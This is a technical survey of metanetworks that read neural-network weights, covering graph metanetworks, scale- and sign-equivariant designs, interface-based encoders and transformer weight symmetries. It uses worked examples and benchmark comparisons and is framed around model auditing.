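A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. It has no weights, but it affects which reorderings of neurons leave the network's function unchanged. The output of the third neuron at the start of the connection is added to that of the third neuron at the end, so both layers must be reordered in the same way. When the graph includes the connection as a set of edges, reordering the neurons at only one end changes the pattern of edges. Both papers also describe graphs for attention layers, although only Lim and colleagues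 tested theirs.

### Labels for inputs, outputs and layers

A plain GNN is equivariant to every reordering of the nodes, including ones that change what the input network computes. Without labels, it would give the same prediction for an image INR and for a copy with its two inputs swapped, which represents a reflected image. Zhou and colleagues had the same problem with their all-neuron NFN and solved it in a similar way. Kofinas and colleagues give each input and output node its own learned label, while all the neurons in a hidden layer share one. These labels let the GNN distinguish individual inputs and outputs while keeping it equivariant to reorderings of the neurons within a hidden layer.

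The shared labels also identify each neuron's layer. A GNN could compute this from the edges, but only after several rounds of message passing. Because a GNN applies the same rule everywhere, it can treat early and late layers differently only if their features differ.

Kofinas and colleagues measured the effect on Navon and colleagues' digit INRs. Removing the labels lowered the accuracy of their message-passing reader, NG-GNN, from 91.4% to 83.9%. It lowered the accuracy of their second reader, NG-T, a transformer that compares every node with every other, from 92.4% to 77.9%. The test removed both kinds of label together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

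DWSNets and NFNs standardised each weight position separately, using its average over the training networks. Kofinas and colleagues also found that this breaks the symmetry, because the same position belongs to unrelated neurons in different networks, so they used one average per layer instead.

### Graph symmetries and weight symmetries

An *automorphism*, or symmetry, of a graph is a reordering of its nodes that maps every edge onto an edge. Lim and colleagues consider automorphisms that leave every input, output and bias node in place and keep weights equal where the architecture forces them to be equal. They proved that if the weights move along with the nodes under such an automorphism, the network computes the same function.

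The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Suppose every neuron in the earlier layers still computes its old value after moving to its new place. Each neuron in the next layer then receives the same values through the same weights, in a different order, so it also computes its old value. The output nodes have not moved, so the network's output is unchanged. For an MLP, these automorphisms are exactly the permutations of neurons within hidden layers. For a simple CNN, they include all reorderings of the hidden channels.

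Anyone who can draw a new architecture's computation graph therefore gets an equivariant metanetwork for it without deriving new layers. The theorem is proved only for computation graphs, though Lim and colleagues conjecture that it extends to the smaller parameter graphs they use in practice. It also doesn't cover function-preserving changes that are not automorphisms, such as rescaling a ReLU neuron.

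The other main result is that a GMN can run the input network. In the two-neuron example, the input node starts at 2, the bias nodes at 1 and all other nodes at 0. A message is again the sender's value times the weight, but the biases are now on edges, and a node replaces its old value instead of adding to it. After one round, h₁ holds ReLU(2·2 − 1·1) = 3 and h₂ holds ReLU(−1·2 + 4·1) = 2. The output node holds only its bias, 1, because the hidden nodes were still at 0 when they sent their messages. In the second round its value becomes 3·3 + 5·2 + 1 = 20, the network's correct output. In general, after k rounds every neuron up to layer k holds the correct value.

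Navon and colleagues had proved a similar result for DWSNets and MLPs, and this one covers any feedforward network. Both are only existence results. The construction for this one needs one round for each layer of the input network, while the GMNs in these papers typically had about four rounds. Kofinas and colleagues built the idea into their design by multiplying each message by a function of the edge features, as a weight multiplies a neuron's value.

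### Predicting accuracy across mixed architectures

Lim and colleagues trained two collections of about 30,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers each. The first contained CNNs that varied in width, depth and type of normalisation. The second contained five types of network: ordinary CNNs, CNNs that read the image as a single row of pixels, networks that treat the image as a set of pixels, ResNets and small vision transformers. The networks had between 970 and 87,658 parameters, and accuracies in the second collection ranged from 7.5% to 87.8%.

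DWSNets and NFNs could not process these collections, so the GMN had two other rivals. One treats the weights as an unordered set and therefore loses all information about how they connect. The other is the approach of Eilertsen and colleagues, a CNN that slides along the flat list of weights. All three had about 750,000 parameters. The table gives Kendall's tau on the mixed collection:

| Training networks | Unordered set | Flat list | GMN |
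|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.559 | 0.883 | 0.908 |
| 1,500 | 0.290 | 0.758 | 0.828 |
| Narrowest networks only, tested on wider ones | 0.380 | 0.566 | 0.780 |

With plenty of training data, the flat-list reader did almost as well as the GMN, ordering about 6% of pairs wrongly compared with about 5%. The gap grew when data was scarce, and grew again when the test networks were wider than any in training. In that last test, the flat-list reader's R² was −0.134, worse than always guessing the average, while the GMN's was 0.768. An auditor is also likely to have to read a network larger than those it was practical to train as examples.

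The comparison leaves out StatNN, which had been the hardest baseline to beat, though Kofinas and colleagues included it in theirs. They built the CNN Wild Park, a dataset of 117,241 checkpoints from 2,800 CIFAR-10 CNNs. These CNNs have two to five layers and residual connections between arbitrary layers, and they vary across three filter sizes and six activation functions. No training run contributed checkpoints to both the training and test sets.

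| Reader | Tau on CNN Wild Park | Without activation labels |
|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.719 | – |
| NG-GNN | 0.804 | 0.778 |
| NG-T | 0.817 | 0.728 |

StatNN ordered about 14% of pairs wrongly and NG-T about 9%. The graph readers also had a label for each neuron's activation function, which StatNN's weight statistics do not contain. Without those labels, NG-T was hardly better than StatNN, but NG-GNN kept most of its lead, so the labels don't explain the whole gain. The collection has about 42 checkpoints per network, so some of the ranking may only involve telling early checkpoints from late ones.

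Graph metanetworks improved little on the NFN at predicting the accuracy of networks that share one architecture. On the greyscale CIFAR-10 networks of Unterthiner and colleagues, NG-T scored 0.935 and a GMN built on a graph transformer 0.938, compared with 0.934 for an NFN and 0.915 for StatNN. The gains were larger on INRs. On the digit INRs where DWSNets had reached 85.71%, NG-T reached 92.4%, and 97.3% after Kofinas and colleagues added *probe features*. These are the values each neuron computes on 64 learned inputs, so the higher score comes partly from running the network. Lim and colleagues repeated the sine-wave test and got an error of 1.13, compared with 1.39 for DWSNets.

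The ability to read several architectures also helps with learned optimisers. Kofinas and colleagues trained one on a small Fashion-MNIST CNN and then used it to train a larger CNN on CIFAR-10. After 1,000 steps, the larger CNN reached 64.4% accuracy with the NG-GNN optimiser, 58.0% with one based on NFNs and 54.8% with Adam, a standard hand-designed optimiser.

### The cost in memory

A GMN needs only one set of learned rules for a whole mixed collection of networks, but it has to hold features for every weight it reads. A weight normally takes up 4 bytes, while 64 numbers per edge take up 256 bytes, and training usually stores these for every round to compute gradients. For a network of 10 million weights, that is about 2.6 GB per round, not counting messages and other intermediate values. NG-T also compares all pairs of neurons, so doubling the number of neurons quadruples the comparisons.

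Lim and colleagues expected existing techniques for very large graphs to extend GMNs to billions of parameters, but had not tested this. Three years later, *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* found that symmetry-aware metanetworks were still largely limited to networks with tens of thousands of parameters. It names one exception, a 2025 system by Knyazev and colleagues that predicts a network's future weights during training. That system processed a language model of about 111 million parameters, but only by sampling 5% of the edges, and each prediction took over 10 seconds. One way to reduce the computation is to pool the graph by merging the nodes of each layer or block after a few rounds.

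### Interfaces instead of neurons

*Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, October 2026) proposed a graph that has far fewer nodes from the start. Its nodes are *interfaces*, groups of neuron positions that must be in the same order wherever they occur. In an MLP, each hidden layer is one interface, shared by the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next. Residual connections force several layers into the same order, so those layers share one interface. The operations between interfaces, such as convolutions and additions, are the *modules*. ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, has 12 interfaces whose order can change. A transformer with 85 million parameters has 301 such interfaces, compared with about 84,000 neuron nodes, so comparing every pair of nodes takes about 90,000 comparisons instead of 7 billion.

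A program works out the interfaces from the network's PyTorch code. Suppose a network joins the outputs of a two-neuron layer and a three-neuron layer into one list and adds the list to the output of a five-neuron layer. The addition forces the five neurons to follow the order of the list, and the join prevents positions from moving between its two parts. The program finds two interfaces, one of size two and one of size three. Of the 120 orderings of the five-neuron layer, only 2! × 3! = 12 are safe. Such constraints are easy to get wrong by hand. Kozyra and Bronstein point out that the attention graph of Kofinas and colleagues permits some reorderings that change the function and misses others that preserve it.

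The Universal Weight Encoder (UWE) is the metanetwork that reads this graph. In each round, it averages the features within every interface into a summary, and the summaries exchange information through attention. It then passes the results back to the weights, and each weight also receives the averages of its row and column, much as in the four-number layer. UWE still stores features for every weight, so its memory use also grows with the input network, but more slowly, because the features of a weight can be short, for instance 16 numbers, while those of an interface position are longer.

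To test transfer between architectures, Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 vision transformers on the CIFAR-100 photographs, 12 for each of 100 architectures with 0.11 to 9.1 million parameters. The task was to predict each network's average loss (a measure of error) on 20 groups of classes for clean, blurred and noisy images, which makes 60 numbers per network. The scores below are Kendall's tau for ranking the 12 networks within an architecture, averaged over architectures absent from the readers' training data. The larger of these architectures had about 2.8 to 9.1 million parameters, while no training network had more than 2.12 million.

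| Reader | New architectures | New and larger architectures |
|---|---|---|
| NG-T | 0.217 | – |
| GMN of Lim and colleagues | 0.377 | 0.402 |
| NG-GNN, original output stage | 0.502 | 0.580 |
| NG-GNN, averaging all nodes | 0.546 | 0.511 |
| UWE, 73,000 parameters | 0.710 | 0.716 |
| UWE, 3.5 million parameters | 0.797 | 0.754 |

The best UWE ordered about 10% of pairs wrongly on new architectures, compared with about 23% for the best NG-GNN. UWE kept its lead on larger networks. Much of the lead comes from attention between interfaces, since removing that step lowered the small UWE's tau from 0.71 to 0.33.

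The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. Kozyra and Bronstein trained each reader once, did little tuning of the rival methods, and had only seven test architectures in the first column and eight in the second. NG-T had to be very small to fit in memory. The 12 networks of each architecture differ mainly in learning rate and amount of training data, and every architecture used the same 12 combinations. A reader could therefore rank the networks well by detecting their training settings, without learning much about what each network computes.

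On older benchmarks, where the architecture is fixed, UWE's results are mixed. With 64 learned probes, it correctly classified 98.2% of the digit INRs and 85.3% of the Fashion-MNIST ones, compared with previous bests of 97.3% and 80.8%. On the small greyscale CIFAR-10 networks, its tau was 0.933, about the same as the hidden-only NFN (0.934) and NG-T (0.935), but lower than that of a metanetwork that also accounts for rescaling (0.941).

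The memory savings are clearer. For one training step on a transformer of 10 million parameters, a UWE with about 0.2 million parameters needed 3.8 GiB, while an NG-GNN of the same size needed 20.6 GiB and a GMN 37.8 GiB. UWE also completed a training step on GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, where the other two ran out of memory before producing an output. That step took about a minute and used 64 GiB. UWE was generally slower than NG-GNN and took about three times as long to train on the smaller transformers.

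These memory tests used input networks with random weights, so they don't show whether UWE can predict anything about a trained network of that size. All the evidence for transfer comes from one family of vision transformers, one dataset and one task. The program that builds the graph also rejects some common components, including rotary position embeddings, which many current language models use to represent word order.

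## Rescaling and sign-flip symmetries: ScaleGMN and quasi-equivariant metanetworks

DWSNets, NFNs and graph metanetworks account only for the symmetry of reordering neurons. The input network's activation function usually adds another symmetry, which changes the size or sign of weights instead of their positions. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) extended the graph approach to respect this symmetry, and *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) did the same for NFN layers.

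### Multiplying by 3 and flipping signs

The first neuron in setting A has incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3. Multiplying the first two by 3 and dividing the third by 3 gives 6, −3 and 1. For x = 2, the neuron now computes 6·2 − 3 = 9 instead of 3, but it still adds 9 to the output, because 9·1 = 3·3. The network therefore still outputs 20. The neuron also stays off at inputs where it was off before, such as x = 0, because tripling a negative total leaves it negative. The same rescaling works for any positive factor a, because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z). A negative factor can change the output. For example, a factor of −1 gives −2, 1 and −3, which turns the neuron off at x = 2 and lowers the output to 11.

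With tanh as the activation function, the sign flip preserves the neuron's contribution to the output, but the tripling does not. At x = 1, the original neuron adds 3·tanh(1) ≈ 2.28. After all three signs flip, it adds −3·tanh(−1), which is the same number because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). After the tripling, it adds 1·tanh(3) ≈ 1.00.

| Activation | Factor on incoming weights and bias | Factor on outgoing weights |
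|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Any positive a | 1/a |
| tanh, sine | −1 | −1 |
| Square (z²) | Any nonzero a | 1/a² |

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues rely on a 2022 theorem by Godfrey and colleagues. It states that, for most practical activation functions, reordering neurons and multiplying each by a suitable factor are the only invertible linear changes before the activation that can be matched by a linear change after it. Sine has one more symmetry because it is periodic. Since sin(π − z) = sin(z), shifting a bias can make up for flipping the signs of the incoming weights. Keeping every bias between −π/2 and π/2 removes this extra symmetry, and the INRs in the ScaleGMN experiments already met that condition.

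These symmetries give each network many more equivalent versions. A digit INR with 64 hidden sine neurons has 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sign patterns in addition to its reorderings, and a ReLU network has infinitely many rescaled versions. Training does not consistently produce any one of these versions. In the digit INRs, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues found positive and negative weights about equally common.

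### How ScaleGMN keeps track of the factors

Suppose a rescaling multiplies the output of neuron j by qⱼ and that of neuron i, in the next layer, by qᵢ. It then multiplies the bias of i by qᵢ and the weight from j to i by qᵢ/qⱼ. ScaleGMN is a graph metanetwork built so that, after every round of message passing, the rescaling multiplies its features by these same factors. The message from j to i must therefore scale only by qᵢ.

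Multiplying the sender's feature by the edge's feature achieves this, because the first scales by qⱼ and the second by qᵢ/qⱼ, so their product scales by qᵢ. In the example, h₁ starts with its bias as its feature. Its message to the output is −1·3 = −3 with the original weights and −3·1 = −3 with the rescaled ones. With the input's feature set to 1, the message from the input to h₁ triples from 2 to 6, as h₁ does. Adding the features would not work, since the message to the output would change from −1 + 3 = 2 to −3 + 1 = −2.

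All the messages reaching a neuron carry that neuron's factor, and so does their sum. The update step then has to combine this sum with the neuron's old features without disturbing the factor. An ordinary MLP would disturb it, so ScaleGMN multiplies two parts entry by entry:

new features = Γv ⊙ MLP(v/‖v‖).

Here v holds the old features and the summed messages, Γ is a learned matrix and ‖v‖ is the length of v. If v triples from (3, 4) to (9, 12), v/‖v‖ stays at (0.6, 0.8), so the MLP's output stays the same. Γv triples, so the product does too. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) gives the general rule that a scale-equivariant function multiplied by a scale-invariant one is scale-equivariant. For sign flips, ScaleGMN can replace MLP(v/‖v‖) with MLP(v) + MLP(−v), which is the same for v and −v.

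To predict a property of the whole network, ScaleGMN removes the factor from each hidden neuron's final features in the same way, then pools the results without regard to order. Input and output neurons cannot change scale, so ScaleGMN uses separate functions for them, which adds parameters.

Messages from later layers to earlier ones are harder to scale correctly. The weight from i to a later neuron k is scaled by qₖ/qᵢ, so multiplying it by k's feature gives a factor of qₖ²/qᵢ instead of qᵢ. Using the reciprocal of the weight gives the right factor, but it turns a weight of 0.001 into 1,000, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues found that this often made training unstable. They also considered dividing by neuron features to update the edges, which was worse. Sign flips avoid the problem because 1/q = q when q is 1 or −1. The two-way version, ScaleGMN-B, was therefore easier to train on tanh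 and sine networks than on ReLU networks.

### How Monomial-NFN shares parameters

Tran, Vo and colleagues instead looked for every linear layer that respects both reordering and rescaling. Their metanetwork, Monomial-NFN, is named after monomial matrices, which have exactly one nonzero entry in each row and column and so reorder and rescale at once.

The four-number layer shows the effect of the extra symmetry. Suppose a rescaling doubles the second column of the same input, whose rows are (1, 3) and (5, 11). The top left output should stay the same, but the mean of the first row rises from 2 to 3.5, so the coefficient of the row mean must be zero. The same argument eliminates the column mean and the overall mean. Only the coefficient of the entry itself remains, so the layer multiplies every entry by the same number.

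The metanetwork layer can mix more weights at the ends of the input network, because inputs and outputs keep their scale. All the weights entering a first-layer neuron are scaled by the same factor as its bias, so the metanetwork layer can add them together. Monomial-NFN's coefficient count grows linearly with the sum of the numbers of layers, inputs and outputs, while the hidden-only NFN's grows with the square of that sum. For the small ReLU classifiers, Monomial-NFN had 0.25 million parameters and the hidden-only NFN had 2.81 million.

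The drawback is that each inner weight's new value depends only on its old one, which Tran, Vo and colleagues acknowledge limits expressive power. For example, the product of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights is a valid quantity to measure because the tripling leaves it unchanged (2·3 = 6 before and 6·1 = 6 after). ScaleGMN can compute this product, but a linear layer cannot, because it cannot multiply two weights.

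### Gains over permutation-only readers

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested ScaleGMN on picture classification from INR weights. The last column uses a training set with 20 extra INRs per picture.

| Reader | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, extra INRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWSNets | 85.7% | 67.1% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| NFN, hidden neurons only | 79.1% | 68.9% | 28.6% | 44.1% |
| NFN, all neurons | 78.5% | 68.2% | 33.4% | 46.6% |
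| NG-GNN | 91.4% | 68.0% | 36.0% | 45.7% |
| ScaleGMN | 96.6% | 80.5% | 36.4% | 56.6% |
| ScaleGMN-B | 96.6% | 80.8% | 38.8% | 57.0% |

ScaleGMN's gains on Fashion-MNIST and the larger CIFAR-10 set are large, and it achieved them without probe features. The table leaves out INR2Array, which used attention without sign symmetry and scored 63.4% on a comparable set of CIFAR-10 INRs in 2023. ScaleGMN also has more parameters than a plain GMN of the same width, so symmetry may not explain the whole difference.

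Training on randomly sign-flipped copies also helped the permutation-only readers, but much less. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised NG-GNN from 68.0% to 72.0% and DWSNets from 67.1% to 71.4%. For ReLU classifiers, training on rescaled copies made the readers worse, and the hidden-only NFN's tau fell from 0.927 to 0.891. Positive scaling factors have no upper limit, so there is no obvious range to sample them from.

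Gains in ranking classifiers by accuracy were much smaller:

| Reader (Kendall's tau) | CIFAR-10, ReLU | House numbers, ReLU | CIFAR-10, tanh | House numbers, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.914 | 0.846 | 0.914 | 0.844 |
| NFN, hidden neurons only | 0.927 | 0.864 | 0.934 | 0.859 |
| NG-GNN | 0.901 | 0.855 | 0.934 | 0.862 |
| ScaleGMN | 0.928 | 0.869 | 0.942 | 0.874 |

On the first set of ReLU networks, the improvement over the NFN is within the noise. On the tanh networks trained on house numbers, ScaleGMN misordered about 6.3% of pairs, compared with about 6.9% for NG-GNN.

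On an editing task, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained ScaleGMN to thicken the digits that INRs encode. ScaleGMN-B had a mean squared error of 0.0189, compared with 0.0238 for NG-GNN and 0.0206 for NG-GNN with 64 probes. The one-way ScaleGMN had an error of 0.0256, about the same as DWSNets and the NFNs. Its early neurons, which an editor also has to change, receive no information from later layers.

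Monomial-NFN's results were closer to the baselines. Its tau on tanh classifiers was 0.939, compared with 0.933 for the hidden-only NFN. It classified 61.2% of Fashion-MNIST INRs correctly, 3 points more than the better NFN, but trailed that NFN by 1.4 points on MNIST. It did about as well as the NFNs at thickening digits and raising the contrast of photographs.

Its advantage appears when the input networks are deliberately rescaled. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand and colleagues, 2026) added a reordered and rescaled copy of each ReLU classifier in the training and test sets, with scaling factors drawn at random between 1 and an upper limit.

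| Reader (Kendall's tau) | No copies | Factors up to 10 | Up to 1,000 | Up to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.915 | 0.894 | 0.523 | 0.516 |
| NFN, hidden neurons only | 0.926 | 0.913 | 0.891 | 0.601 |
| NFN, all neurons | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| NG-GNN | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.858 | 0.851 |
| Monomial-NFN | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 |

At the largest rescaling factors, the hidden-only NFN misordered about 20% of pairs and Monomial-NFN misordered 4%. This difference matters more for audits than the small gains on ordinary model zoos. Rescaling does not change a network's behaviour, so a supplier with something to hide could use it to make a permutation-only metanetwork's predictions less accurate.

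### Converting weights to a standard form first

A simpler approach is to rescale every input network to one standard form and then use any permutation-equivariant reader. For a ReLU neuron, one can divide the incoming weights and bias by their joint length and multiply the outgoing weights by it. The original neuron's incoming values (2, −1) have length √5 ≈ 2.24, so they become (0.89, −0.45), and its outgoing weight becomes 3√5 ≈ 6.71. The tripled copy's incoming values (6, −3) have length 6.71, so after rescaling, its incoming values and outgoing weight match the original's. Zhao and colleagues describe similar conversions in Bayesian methods, where the conversions stop a sampler from treating copies of one network as different solutions.

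The conversion is unstable for neurons with very small incoming weights. The pairs (0.000001, 0) and (0, 0.000001) make almost no difference to the output, but the conversion turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so tiny errors in the weights determine the metanetwork's input.

Signs cause a similar problem. One possible rule is to flip every tanh neuron whose bias is negative. A neuron with weights 2 and 3 and bias 0.01 then stays as it is, while one with the same weights and bias −0.01 ends up with weights −2 and −3 and bias 0.01. The two neurons behave almost identically, but their standard forms are far apart. Taking the absolute value of every feature avoids this jump but loses information, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) become the same even though flipping the whole neuron doesn't turn one into the other. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also tried absolute values inside ScaleGMN, and in some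 cases these worked better than the sum of two MLPs.

ScaleGMN converts features to a standard form inside each layer by dividing by ‖v‖. Converting the weights once and passing them to a metanetwork that handles only permutation symmetry would take less compute. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues did not compare the two methods, so it is unclear how much of ScaleGMN's gain the second would recover.

### Equal functions that no known symmetry connects

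Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even if no combination of reordering and rescaling turns one into the other. The three networks below each have three hidden neurons and an output bias of 1. Each cell gives a neuron's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight.

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, duplicated neuron | 2, −1, 1 | 2, −1, 2 | −1, 4, 5 |
| D, duplicated neuron | 2, −1, 4 | 2, −1, −1 | −1, 4, 5 |
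| E, dead neuron | 2, −1, 3 | 0, −1, 7 | −1, 4, 5 |

All three compute the same function as setting A. In C and D, neurons 1 and 2 always have equal values, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, which is 3 in both. In E, neuron 2 receives −1 whatever the input, so ReLU always outputs 0 and the outgoing weight of 7 has no effect. For x = 2, each network outputs 9 + 10 + 1 = 20. Rescaling cannot turn C into D, because any factor other than 1 would change the incoming weights. It also cannot turn E's incoming weight of 0 into 2.

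Exact duplicates and exact zeros are rare in trained networks, but neurons in deeper layers can be dead without them. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives only zero or positive inputs, because they come from ReLU. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it always outputs zero, even after any small change to the weights.

Sussmann showed that the only symmetries of tanh networks are reordering neurons and flipping signs, and there are partial counterparts for ReLU networks. According to Zhao and colleagues, Petzka and colleagues proved that the only symmetries of two-layer ReLU networks are reordering neurons and positive rescaling, excluding degenerate cases such as two neurons that switch on at the same boundary. For deeper ReLU networks with every layer wider than the input, Grigsby and colleagues proved only that some sizeable part of weight space has no further symmetries.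 In their experiments, extra symmetries became less likely in wider networks and more likely in deeper ones.

Respecting the known symmetries therefore removes some but not all of the ambiguity from a weight-level explanation. ScaleGMN gives the same output for all reorderings and rescalings of C, but it may give a different output for D. A person explaining D from its weights might report that neuron 2 partly cancels neuron 1, whereas in C the two push in the same direction. Deleting neuron 2 and rerunning the network also gives inconsistent results. For x = 2, the output becomes 14 in C and 23 in D, and stays at 20 in E. Claims about a single neuron apply only to one way of writing the function, and an auditor who cares about behaviour needs claims that hold for all of them.

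However, a metanetwork that ignores scale loses any information that scale contains about how a network was trained. Eilertsen and colleagues could predict the optimiser and initialisation method from a network's weights, and part of the evidence may lie in weight differences that do not affect the network's function.

### What quasi-equivariance relaxes

Strict equivariance is a stronger condition than an editor needs to keep equivalent networks equivalent. Suppose an editor changes the neuron (2, −1, 3) to (2, −1, 4). Given the tripled copy (6, −3, 1), a strictly equivariant editor must return (6, −3, 4/3). But (2, −1, 4) or (12, −6, 2/3) would work equally well, since all three compute the same function. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* replaces the condition F(gθ) = gF(θ) with F(gθ) = g′F(θ), where g′ can be any symmetry and may depend on both g and θ. This looser condition works for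 an editor that outputs a complete set of weights, but a correction to be added to the original weights must still match their scale. A metanetwork that predicts a number must still return the same number for equivalent networks.

Tran, Guérand and colleagues argue that strict equivariance reduces expressive power because it forces so many coefficients to zero, as in Monomial-NFN's inner layers. They propose F(θ) = α(θ)β(θ), where β is an existing equivariant layer and α outputs a symmetry to apply to β's result. For ReLU networks, α gives each neuron a positive factor close to 1, which a small network computes from summary statistics like StatNN's. This works only for continuous symmetries, because a continuous α cannot switch between neuron orders or sign patterns and so has to be constant for those symmetries.

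Adding this layer to Monomial-NFN raised its tau on the ReLU classifiers from 0.922 to 0.926 with 4% more parameters. Enlarging Monomial-NFN by 69% instead gave 0.923. The score stayed at 0.923 or 0.924 on rescaled copies. On small transformers, whose attention heads have a continuous general linear symmetry, tau rose from 0.905 to 0.911 for image classifiers and from 0.910 to 0.914 for text classifiers. Accuracy on INRs rose by 1 to 2 points.

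The theory does not explain these gains. In all of these tasks, an invariant stage follows the new layer, and its output does not change when a symmetry is applied to its input. Since α(θ) is a symmetry, the prediction from α(θ)β(θ) must equal the prediction from β(θ) alone. An edited network would likewise compute the same function with or without α. The improvements must therefore come from something else, perhaps from places where the implementation departs from exact symmetry. The INRs may be one such case. They use sine activations, for which positive factors other than 1 are not symmetries, so the factors can change the prediction. However, sign-flipped copies are then no longer guaranteed to receive the same prediction.

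## Reading small language models: training-data mixture and fine-tuning detection

Most metanetworks described so far read MLPs and small image classifiers. Language models are transformers, whose attention layers can be rewritten in many ways beyond reordering and rescaling neurons. In October 2026, Wolanowsky and colleagues published Graph Metanetworks for Transformers (GMT), a graph design that respects these rewritings. They framed their auditing questions as three small tasks: predicting the mixture of texts a model learned from, detecting fine-tuning (further training on new text), and locating the weights that fine-tuning changed.

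### Heads and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a character or a piece of a word. Its *embedding* matrix has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model starts by looking up the row for each token in the text. These d numbers per token are the *residual stream*. Each later layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. At the end, an *unembedding* matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

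The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer is an MLP that processes each token separately. The attention layer moves information between tokens, using several parallel *heads*. A head multiplies each token's d numbers by a query matrix W^q and by a key matrix W^k, which gives two shorter lists of d_k numbers, the token's query and its key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first token takes from the second. A value matrix W^v and an output matrix W^O determine what information it takes.

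### The general linear symmetry

For two tokens with stream values x and y, the head's score is x W^q (W^k)ᵀ yᵀ, up to a constant. The two matrices therefore affect the score only through their product W^q(W^k)ᵀ. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W^q by W^qG and W^k by W^k(G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged. This is the *general linear symmetry*. Here is an example in which G has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1):

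| | Original rows | Rewritten rows |
|---|---|---|
| W^q | (1, 2) and (0, 1) | (4, 3) and (1, 1) |
| W^k | (3, 1) and (0, 2) | (2, −1) and (−2, 4) |
| W^q(W^k)ᵀ | (5, 4) and (1, 2) | (5, 4) and (1, 2) |

Seven of the eight weights have changed. For x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), the original query is (1, 2) and the key is (0, 2), so the score is 4. The rewritten query and key are (4, 3) and (−2, 4), and the score is −8 + 12 = 4.

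In an MLP, an activation function sits between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, so few changes to the incoming weights can be undone in the outgoing ones. Nothing sits between the query and key matrices, so any invertible G can be applied to one and undone in the other. In a head with 64 query dimensions, G has 64² = 4,096 free entries. The value and output matrices also matter only through their product, W^vW^O, so they have the same kind of symmetry, with its own G.

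### The other symmetries of a language model

Wolanowsky and colleagues went through a complete language model part by part and collected the changes that preserve its function:

| Part | Allowed change |
|---|---|
| Embedding and unembedding | Reorder the vocabulary in both |
| Residual stream | Reorder its d positions, in the same way everywhere |
| Query and key matrices of a head | Insert any invertible matrix and its inverse |
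| Value and output matrices of a head | Insert another invertible matrix and its inverse |
| Heads of one attention layer | Put them in any order |
| Feed-forward layer | Reorder its hidden neurons |

For a model with V tokens, L blocks, H heads per block and d_ff hidden neurons in each feed-forward layer, the group is

S(V) × S(d) × ∏ [(GL(d_k) × GL(d_v)) ≀ S(H) × S(d_ff)],

where the product runs over the L blocks and GL(n) is the set of invertible n × n matrices. The symbol ≀ means that each head has its own pair of matrices and that whole heads can also change places.

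Residual connections link all the model's layers, so the same reordering of the stream must apply throughout. The normalisation layers rescale the stream using its mean and spread, which don't depend on order, so these layers still work if their own parameters are reordered the same way. The unembedding then undoes the reordering.

Reordering the vocabulary is a weaker kind of symmetry because it preserves a model's predictions only if the text is renumbered to match. A metanetwork that respects this symmetry cannot identify which embedding row belongs to the letter "e", even when all its input models share one vocabulary.

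The list also omits some rescalings. For example, doubling a normalisation layer's parameters at one stream position and halving the weights that read that position leaves the output unchanged but changes GMT's input. Wolanowsky and colleagues leave such rescalings to future work and suggest converting the weights to a standard form before GMT reads them. Until the rescalings are handled, a supplier could use them to disturb GMT's predictions, as with the permutation-only readers of ReLU networks.

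### Transformer-NFN, the fixed-architecture predecessor

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) had already worked out the attention part of this group in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*. They proved that reordering heads and inserting invertible matrices are the only symmetries of an attention layer if its matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same query-key product. The proof relies on the fact that heads with different query-key products cannot cancel each other out for every input.

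Their metanetwork, Transformer-NFN, shares coefficients the way an NFN does. A layer that is linear in the weights would have to ignore the query matrix, because G includes a transformation that doubles every entry of that matrix and would therefore double any weighted sum of them. Transformer-NFN therefore also takes the entries of W^q(W^k)ᵀ and W^vW^O as inputs, which makes its layers quadratic in the weights. Each position in the query-key product has its own coefficient, so a layer works only for transformers of one width.

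To test Transformer-NFN, Tran and colleagues trained small transformers with two blocks of two heads and saved 126,552 checkpoints, about half from models that classify MNIST digits and half from models that sort news articles by topic. In ranking the digit models by accuracy, Transformer-NFN reached a Kendall's tau of 0.905, compared with 0.881 for StatNN. On the news models it reached 0.910, compared with 0.879 for the best baseline, a plain MLP on the weights. In both cases, it ordered about 5% of pairs wrongly, and the best baseline about 6%. Among digit models with an accuracy above 80%, its lead was smaller, with a tau of 0.888 compared with 0.884 for boosted decision trees.

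Most of the evidence was in the transformer blocks. Transformer-NFN scored 0.902 and 0.909 when given only the block weights, but 0.424 on the digit models when given only the embedding.

### How GMT draws a head

The earlier graph metanetworks of Lim and colleagues and of Kofinas and colleagues represent attention with a single row of nodes for the dimensions of all heads, and the query, key and value weights all attach to these nodes. This graph allows some exchanges that change the model and omits some that leave it unchanged.

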